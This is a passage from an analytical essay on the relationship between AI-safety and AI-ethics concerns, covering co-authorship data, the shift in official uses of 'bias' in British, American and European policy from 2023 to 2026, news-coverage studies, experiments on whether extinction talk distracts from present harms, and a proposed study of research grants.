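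If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about 51 per cent of collaborations would have stayed inside one community, compared with the actual 83 per cent. That gap is large, but smaller than a reader might assume from "over 80 per cent" alone. Specialists in any two subjects would also tend to work with others in their own field. Telling whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart would require measuring another pair of fields, such as computer vision and language processing, in the same way.

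The network also looks less divided when indirect links are counted. Roytburg and Miller counted the pairs of authors connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Such chains linked 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent of mixed pairs. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be linked in this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Even so, the figure for mixed pairs was below the 21.5 per cent they found when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

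They suspected that the separation came from the distraction argument and from engineers' complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a program. Their data cannot test either explanation, because lists of co-authors don't show why people did or didn't work together.

The keywords also affected these results. "Testing" and "validation" were on the safety list, so a study of biased hiring software that mentioned validation would have been classed as mixed. In the network, 51 per cent of authors had keywords from both lists, and the results depend heavily on which side they are counted on.

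| | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 to 2025, without the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML | 2020 to 2025 |
| Papers searched | 102,329 | 69,290 |
| Method | Keywords, then a language model | A language model in two stages |
| Safety includes | Robustness and explainability of AI in general | Mainly highly capable systems, and the study of how models work |
| Safety papers | 2,874 | 2,182 |
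| Ethics papers | 2,959 | 4,226 |
| Mixed papers | 609 | No such category |

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that both studies had examined. Silva and Oduro's model gave the same label to 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but to only 27 per cent of the 1,882 they had labelled safety. It labelled nearly a third of those 1,882 papers as research on reliability, such as making image recognition robust, another third as ordinary machine learning, and the remaining tenth as ethics.

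## 2021 to 2026: official usage moves away from bias

By 2025 the machine-learning conferences accepted more papers on safety than on ethics. Politicians had begun to change their priorities before that. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had worried in 2015 that talk of extinction would put off students, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Extinction, which the open letter of 2015 had not mentioned, was the only specific harm from AI in the statement.

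### Hinton's comparison

Rolling Stone asked Hinton that summer about the risks Timnit Gebru had described in the paper over which she lost her job at Google. He answered, as quoted by Silva and Oduro, that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

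Tegmark's point is true but does little to settle the question, because it would rank any chance of extinction, however small, above every other problem. Hinton compares threats to humanity as a whole, and by that measure bias will nearly always look minor because it harms only some groups. Silva and Oduro object that this measure favours people whom discrimination does not affect, and they point out that the racism behind much biased software once justified slavery, a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. That is a good reason to take racism seriously as a large-scale danger, but it does not make a skewed loan program comparable to extinction. Hinton's claim still depends on how likely a takeover is.

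The distraction argument also returned. In June 2022, after a Google engineer had said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, Gebru and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell wrote in the *Washington Post* that people needed "to act now to prevent this distraction". They blamed corporations that profit when the public overestimates their products. In 2016 Crawford had blamed billionaires for worrying about the wrong thing, whereas Gebru and Mitchell suggested that talk of superhuman machines was good for business. Their argument was easy to apply to the three chief executives who signed a statement about extinction, but harder to apply to Hinton or Bengio. In June 2023 *Nature*, which had printed Crawford and Calo's article seven years earlier, ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

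### The British institute

The British government founded the world's first AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised that the institute would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. They also mentioned tools for checking training data for bias. The following February, the institute's account of its testing methods included a case study of bias in language models.

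On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how criminals and hostile states could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and set up a new team on criminal misuse.

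Kyle insisted in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the new remit as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement. But we can't tell from an announcement how many people had worked on bias, and if few had, Kyle had mainly withdrawn a promise rather than ended existing work. He told Parliament that his department dealt with discrimination elsewhere, for instance through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned" and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address these harms.

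Kyle's reason, given in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they are scientists and not politicians. He had a point, since the COMPAS dispute had shown that no formula can determine which errors are unfair. Scientists can still measure the errors and let others judge whether they are unfair, roughly as Buolamwini and Gebru had done with face analysis software.

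Crime and national security took up most of the space that bias had lost. Only one passage in Kyle's written statement covers loss of control. It cites a report led by Bengio and warns that danger may come "from the models themselves".

### "Ideological bias"

In the United States the word changed meaning. Three days after his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump had already revoked. Biden's order had covered both of the older concerns, with a section on civil rights and a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

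A second order followed on 23 July 2025. Trump announced it by saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reported. Under this order, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

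- *Truth-seeking*: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

Companies can meet the duty to be open about such judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. If a company breaks the principles and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system. The order also told officials to make exceptions for national security.

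Trump's main example of bias was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures. Google's Gemini had done this in early 2024. Kate Crawford had raised the underlying question in 2017, when she asked whose idea of neutrality should govern a page of pictures of chief executives. The answer is easy for the Founding Fathers, because a historical picture should match the record. It is harder for an imaginary engineer or nurse, and the order has no rule for that case.

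Another of his examples, a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, fits the older meaning of bias as unequal treatment of a group. But the order's general target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), under which it lists the concepts of systemic racism and "unconscious bias". Under a rule for unbiased AI, an agency could now accuse a developer of ideology for building the concept of unconscious bias into a model's answers. The order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", so it uses terms from both sides of the older quarrel.

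The largest change concerns intention. Most research on algorithmic bias has studied unintended harm, while the neutrality principle covers only what developers encode on purpose. In April 2025 Trump had also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which covers unintended discrimination.

Late in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in their own models. The orders may have encouraged them, but both companies also had to satisfy customers of all political views.

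### The US standards agency

NIST, the standards agency that had measured racial gaps in face recognition in 2019, had to change its wording. It told scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The list included terms used by both camps. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

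NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, describes trustworthy systems as, among other things, fair, "with their harmful biases managed". In July 2025 the White House told NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. Those topics did not include bias, and in August 2026 the wording on bias was still on NIST's website, under a notice that a revision was in progress.

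In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which had begun with more than 280 organisations. One of the consortium's six task groups has "Bias Effects" in its title. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not unfair treatment of groups of people. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Another task group, on chemical and biological security, is restarting after a break, so work on one kind of mass harm continues under the consortium's new name.

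### Company frameworks for extreme risks

Since 2023 the leading developers have also published frameworks for extreme risks, which are based on thresholds. For example, a company tests whether a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and if it could, the company must add safeguards before going further. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so under them a model could work much worse for Black users, or put them at a disadvantage in housing or employment, without the company having to add safeguards.

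They name two exceptions. NVIDIA, the chip maker, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which requires review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes harm from "ordinary, non-malicious use", such as discriminatory results.

These exceptions weaken one defence of the other companies, which is that discrimination cannot fit a framework built on thresholds. A gap in error rates is easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive. A better defence is that companies deal with bias in other documents. Microsoft still lists fairness first among its principles, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from stereotype tests alongside new models. But companies rarely commit in those documents to holding back a model that does badly. They make that kind of promise in their frameworks for extreme risks.

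### Laws that kept the older meaning

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still uses "bias" much as Barocas and Selbst did. Article 10 requires the makers of high-risk systems to examine the data used to develop them for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. They must then take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, rates people's credit or helps police assess suspects.

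The Act also allows makers of high-risk systems to process data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law generally forbids, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Without it, they could not compare error rates by ethnicity. The Act does not specify a fairness metric, so two companies could satisfy Article 10 with measures as different as Northpointe's and ProPublica's.

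These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay applies to all the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping, so it does not show that European legislators had lost interest in bias in particular.

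The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models were not postponed and began to apply in August 2025. An early draft of the accompanying code of practice listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. The final version requires signatories to assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation, but not discrimination. This is one of the few cases in which a revised text dropped bias and kept catastrophic risks. The drafters could reasonably answer that other parts of the Act already dealt with discrimination, but legislators then postponed those parts.

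American states also passed laws against bias in the older sense. The best known is Colorado's, on "algorithmic discrimination". In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's, on the ground that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Pedro Domingos had made much the same argument in 2020. The argument has some force where a prediction is accurate and the only complaint is about unequal outcomes, but none in cases like the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied or the face analysis software, where correcting a plain fault also reduced the bias. In August 2026, civil-rights advocates were warning that federal policy could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

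International declarations have also moved away from bias. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 mentioned both "bias mitigation" and the possibility of catastrophic harm. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and of shared alerts about serious incidents. An outside tester could look for bias, but neither promise is specifically about it. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It has no separate heading for unfair treatment of groups, and the title of the Prime Minister's Office release was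 about keeping humans "in control of AI".

### News coverage after 2021

Newspapers still wrote about bias as governments moved away from the term. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published in the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. A quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality, and over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

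*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a much larger study that covers the period of the extinction statement. It used a language model to summarise and classify the harms described in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count under several headings.

| Kind of harm | Share of 16,312 articles |
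|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| – economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| – deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| – privacy | 13.6% |
| – discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential danger, but jobs and deception appeared in far more than either topic. These figures are rough. The researchers checked the model's labels against their own on 1,060 summaries and judged about 15 per cent of its labels plainly wrong. They could not collect most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. Their sample ends before the British and American changes of 2025, so it cannot show how reporters responded to them.

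The political pattern of news coverage overlaps with the shift in the meaning of "bias". In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a companion study of six countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that 20 per cent of the American articles dealt with discrimination or toxic content. The share was highest in right-leaning outlets, at 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in left-leaning ones. In Britain in 2018, by contrast, Brennen and Nielsen found that discrimination was mainly a theme of the left-leaning press.

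Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets often wrote about different things. Left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because face recognition had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning ones reported on Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers, on chatbots that might favour the left because they were trained on Wikipedia, and on filters that flagged insults to women more readily than the same insults to men. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so 36 per cent is around 165 articles. All of them appeared before Trump returned to office, which suggests that his orders adopted a meaning of "bias" already common in the conservative press.

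## Tests of whether one concern displaces the other

By 2025 the British government had dropped bias from the remit of its AI institute, and the drafters of Europe's code for the most powerful models had dropped discrimination. Neither decision shows that fear of catastrophe motivated it. A few researchers have looked for causal evidence, and almost all of them tested Kate Crawford's 2016 claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

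### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

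Participants then rated existential dangers, present harms and benefits. In February 2024 Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They came to think that this question mixed up an outcome's probability with its importance, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

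People who had read headlines about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe higher, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | February, 3,000 Americans | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
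| Can AI cause them? | June, 4,800 Americans | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would the impact be? | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How great would the impact be? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

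The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Without the correction, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if all 69 were false.

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in February is clearly more than chance. The other, a fall in the rated impact of present harms in May, just missed the threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could also be chance. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically"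 make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers, but they could have missed a small one. The control group read nothing, so reading any bad news about AI might have made the other participants more uneasy about everything, which would hide a slight shift away from present harms. Those harms also included misinformation and lost jobs, so concern about bias in particular could have fallen while concern about the others rose.

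A rating scale also lets participants give every danger a 9, whereas a newspaper editor cannot put every story on the front page. Participants rated existential dangers and present harms about equal in impact, which looks like the scope neglect that Yudkowsky described in 2008. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to how people would divide money or time. In February and May, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

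Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2017 study of bias in word vectors, called the article a good opportunity to admit that he had been wrong to take the distraction argument seriously, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He thought the argument was also wrong about campaigns, because the people working on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

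Extinction may attract less public attention than other concerns about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about extinction do little to mobilise the public, while warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health do better. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which has a practical interest in which messages succeed. The study measured how well each message worked, not whether it displaced other concerns, but a message that moves few people is unlikely to displace much.

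### Five indicators from 2023

In late 2023 Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for displacement using five indicators from public life instead of a survey. Catastrophe had been in the news since the spring, with the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Grunewald asked whether concern about present harms had declined since then. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) later relied on this analysis.

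One test was policy. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. At the British summit at Bletchley Park, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out but gave it less weight than the order, because an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers. The organisers had said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias. Policy is a poor test of cause, because nobody knows what the order would have contained without the extinction statement.

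Grunewald also estimated how Google searches about extinction affected searches about other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2 standard deviations, an increase small enough to be chance. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign group, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

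The estimates are causal only if no other event affects both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. For example, a televised hearing about both extinction and bias would increase both kinds of search without either causing the other.

Grunewald also counted the Twitter followers of people who campaign on present harms. These follower counts grew at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it, and some, including the linguist Emily Bender's, jumped suddenly. This is the weakest of the five indicators, because following someone takes little effort and a public quarrel can win followers for both sides.

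Funding is a closer measure of what the critics feared. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much a year. Its support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. But foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities set before the extinction statement. Ford was also unlikely to have spent its money on controlling superintelligence, so its grants are weak evidence about funders that might pay for either kind of work.

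The last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and climate change may have taken attention from it. The share of deaths from air pollution has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster if people had worried less about the climate. Grunewald drew no firm conclusion from this, and thought the five indicators together gave only "some reason" to doubt displacement.

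### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and six other philosophers and social scientists, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, took a different approach. They collected versions of the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs and rewrote them as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
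2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

- *Hype and investment.* Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They thought ChatGPT a simpler explanation both for the money and for the growing fear, and pointed out that investment could also pay for work on present harms.
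- *Executives.* Heads of companies signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics and others with no product to sell. Executives in tobacco and energy also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing the risks down, so their prominence probably comes from money and power.
- *Companies and the future.* Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature. Frightening people about the future would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.
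- *Politicians.* In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They answered the second premise by arguing that attention is not always a fixed quantity, citing Grunewald. They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. They concluded that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", though some distraction could occur.

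This is a fair reply to critics who had asserted a cause without evidence. But Swoboda and colleagues state the critics' argument in a form that is easier to refute. Their first premise requires all four effects, so disproving one refutes it, while a critic needs only one of the four to be real and distracting. Their answer about executives also misses part of the complaint. Gebru's point was that powerful people *use* talk of extinction, which could be true even if their power has another source.

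The evidence about politicians has changed most since they wrote. The British institute's new remit and the final European code are better examples for the critics than any available in 2024, though the British remit mainly covers crime and national security.

### Readers and institutions

Suppose a research council gives eight of its ten fellowships on AI and society to people who study bias. A year later, after a wave of warnings about extinction, it gives four to people who study bias and four to people who study loss of control. Every committee member might still rate bias 9 out of 10 as a concern, so a survey of them would show no displacement, even though the number of fellowships for bias had halved.

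The strongest reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that they tested individual readers, while displacement may happen in institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the result counts against a simple version of distraction in individuals, but say that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting. Experiments on readers cannot detect when a regulator rewrites a remit or an editor reassigns a reporter.

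In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and three co-authors wrote in the magazine *Noema* that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. They worried that concern about extinction by AI would draw attention away from dangers such as climate change and pandemics. A participant who reads five headlines alone at a computer gets no such cues, so an online experiment would miss any distraction that spreads through conferences, hiring committees and conversations with ministers.

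In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) counted publications, grants and policy documents to compare research on bias with research on whether robots could have rights, another subject that critics call speculative.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Grants per publication | 0.14 | 0.43 |
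| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides call the pattern a "blind spot" for present harms, but the figures suggest something closer to the opposite. Research on bias had three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents as research on robot rights. Karthikeyan and Boudourides state that their results do not show that one subject displaces the other, and robot rights are not the same subject as loss of control. Researchers could also count publications, grants and policy documents for work on catastrophe.

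*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers how developers describe the risks of their own models. In 2022 the largest category in their descriptions was "AI system safety", a broad heading that includes ordinary failures. By 2024 the discrimination and toxicity category had more than doubled and overtaken it. Warnings of extinction reached governments and front pages during those years, but they evidently did not stop developers from writing about bias.

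### The reverse question

All these studies test whether fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about bias. The record from 2015 to 2020 raises the opposite possibility, that talk of bias may have delayed serious work on loss of control. Google's head of AI called biased data "the real safety question", most companies that published AI principles promised fairness and said nothing about superintelligence, and the European Commission's experts moved general AI to a footnote.

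No published study appears to have tested whether reading about AI's present harms reduces concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about present harms, and their article plots that group's ratings of existential danger in the June experiment. But it does not estimate the effect, because they set out to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. They have made their data public, so anyone could calculate the effect on individual readers. It may not mirror the effect of reading about extinction. Learning that a hiring program rejects women might make a reader more suspicious of AI in general, or might give the impression that its dangers are familiar ones that the law can handle.

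The closest evidence about institutions comes from American states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with a catalogue of research on AI risks. Unfair discrimination appeared in 61 per cent of the state reports and 63 per cent of the research documents. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes appeared in none of the state reports and 48 per cent of the research documents. For cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm, the figures were 16 per cent and 57 per cent.

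This would be expected if bias had become the standard way for officials to describe what is wrong with AI, but also if state committees wrote about things that states control. Eleven of the 18 said they wanted to help their state's economy and ten wanted to improve government services, and neither aim leads naturally to superintelligence. Only 16 per cent mentioned environmental harm and 5 per cent the loss of human autonomy, and concern about bias is an unlikely reason for either omission. The research documents were also bound to mention more dangers, because the catalogue's compilers had chosen documents that classified AI risks.

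A stronger argument that work on loss of control was delayed concerns researchers' reputations. A researcher who raised the risk in 2018 could expect someone to call it a distraction, and some may have kept quiet or chosen another subject. Viktoriya Krakovna thought that alarmist coverage had already put researchers off. If so, the warnings were part of the reason the risk was neglected.

The best argument against the claim that talk of bias delayed attention to extinction risk is that AI systems were much weaker between 2015 and 2020. Officials took up extinction risk within months of ChatGPT's release, although talk of bias continued, which suggests they had been waiting for more capable systems. Talk of bias could still have caused a delay of a year or two, which could matter if safety research takes a long time to produce results.

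### A study that could settle it

Grants would provide the best data, because they have dates, amounts and written descriptions, and because a dollar spent on one project cannot pay for another. Researchers would need applications from 2012 to 2024, including rejected ones, from many public and private funders. People would read each one and classify it as being about bias, loss of control, both or neither.

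Some funders run a single competition for all research on AI and society, while others keep separate budgets. Displacement should be much stronger where projects compete for the same money, so funders with separate budgets can serve as a comparison. ChatGPT's release affected both kinds of funder, and the comparison would remove its effect if, apart from any displacement, both would have responded to it in the same way.

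The study would test for changes after two events, ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS in May 2016 and the extinction statement in May 2023. The table gives the expected results for funders with a single competition, compared with other funders.

| If this is true | Grants on loss of control after May 2016 | Grants on bias after May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of bias displaced work on loss of control | Fewer | No difference |
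| Talk of extinction displaced work on bias | No difference | Fewer |
| Each displaces the other | Fewer | Fewer |
| Each draws attention to the other | More | More |
| Neither affects the other | No difference | No difference |

Displacement is hard to detect in grant counts because few funders supported work on loss of control before 2016, and a funder that made one such grant a year could not cut back much. Rejected applications would show whether committees were refusing researchers' requests for money, but most funders keep them confidential.

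An experiment on grant reviewers could avoid that problem for the present day. Each reviewer would read a briefing on extinction, bias or an unrelated subject, then divide $10 million among four projects, on bias, loss of control, crop disease and batteries. The last two are included because, as Grunewald pointed out, new concern about one AI risk might draw resources from outside AI. If reviewers who read about extinction gave more to loss of control than those who read the unrelated briefing, and correspondingly less to crop disease and batteries, concern about extinction would not have displaced concern about bias. If they gave the bias project $2 million and the other group gave it $3 million, that would be displacement, however important they said bias was.

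The experiment could not show what happened between 2015 and 2020, but researchers' careers might. Roytburg and Miller used papers from 2020 onwards to score researchers by how much of their work was about safety or ethics. Someone could extend the scores back to 2014 and look for people who changed subject after 2016. There would be few enough people to trace, because Roytburg and Miller found that about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. Interviewers could then ask the people who wrote those papers what they had wanted to work on and what had stopped them.
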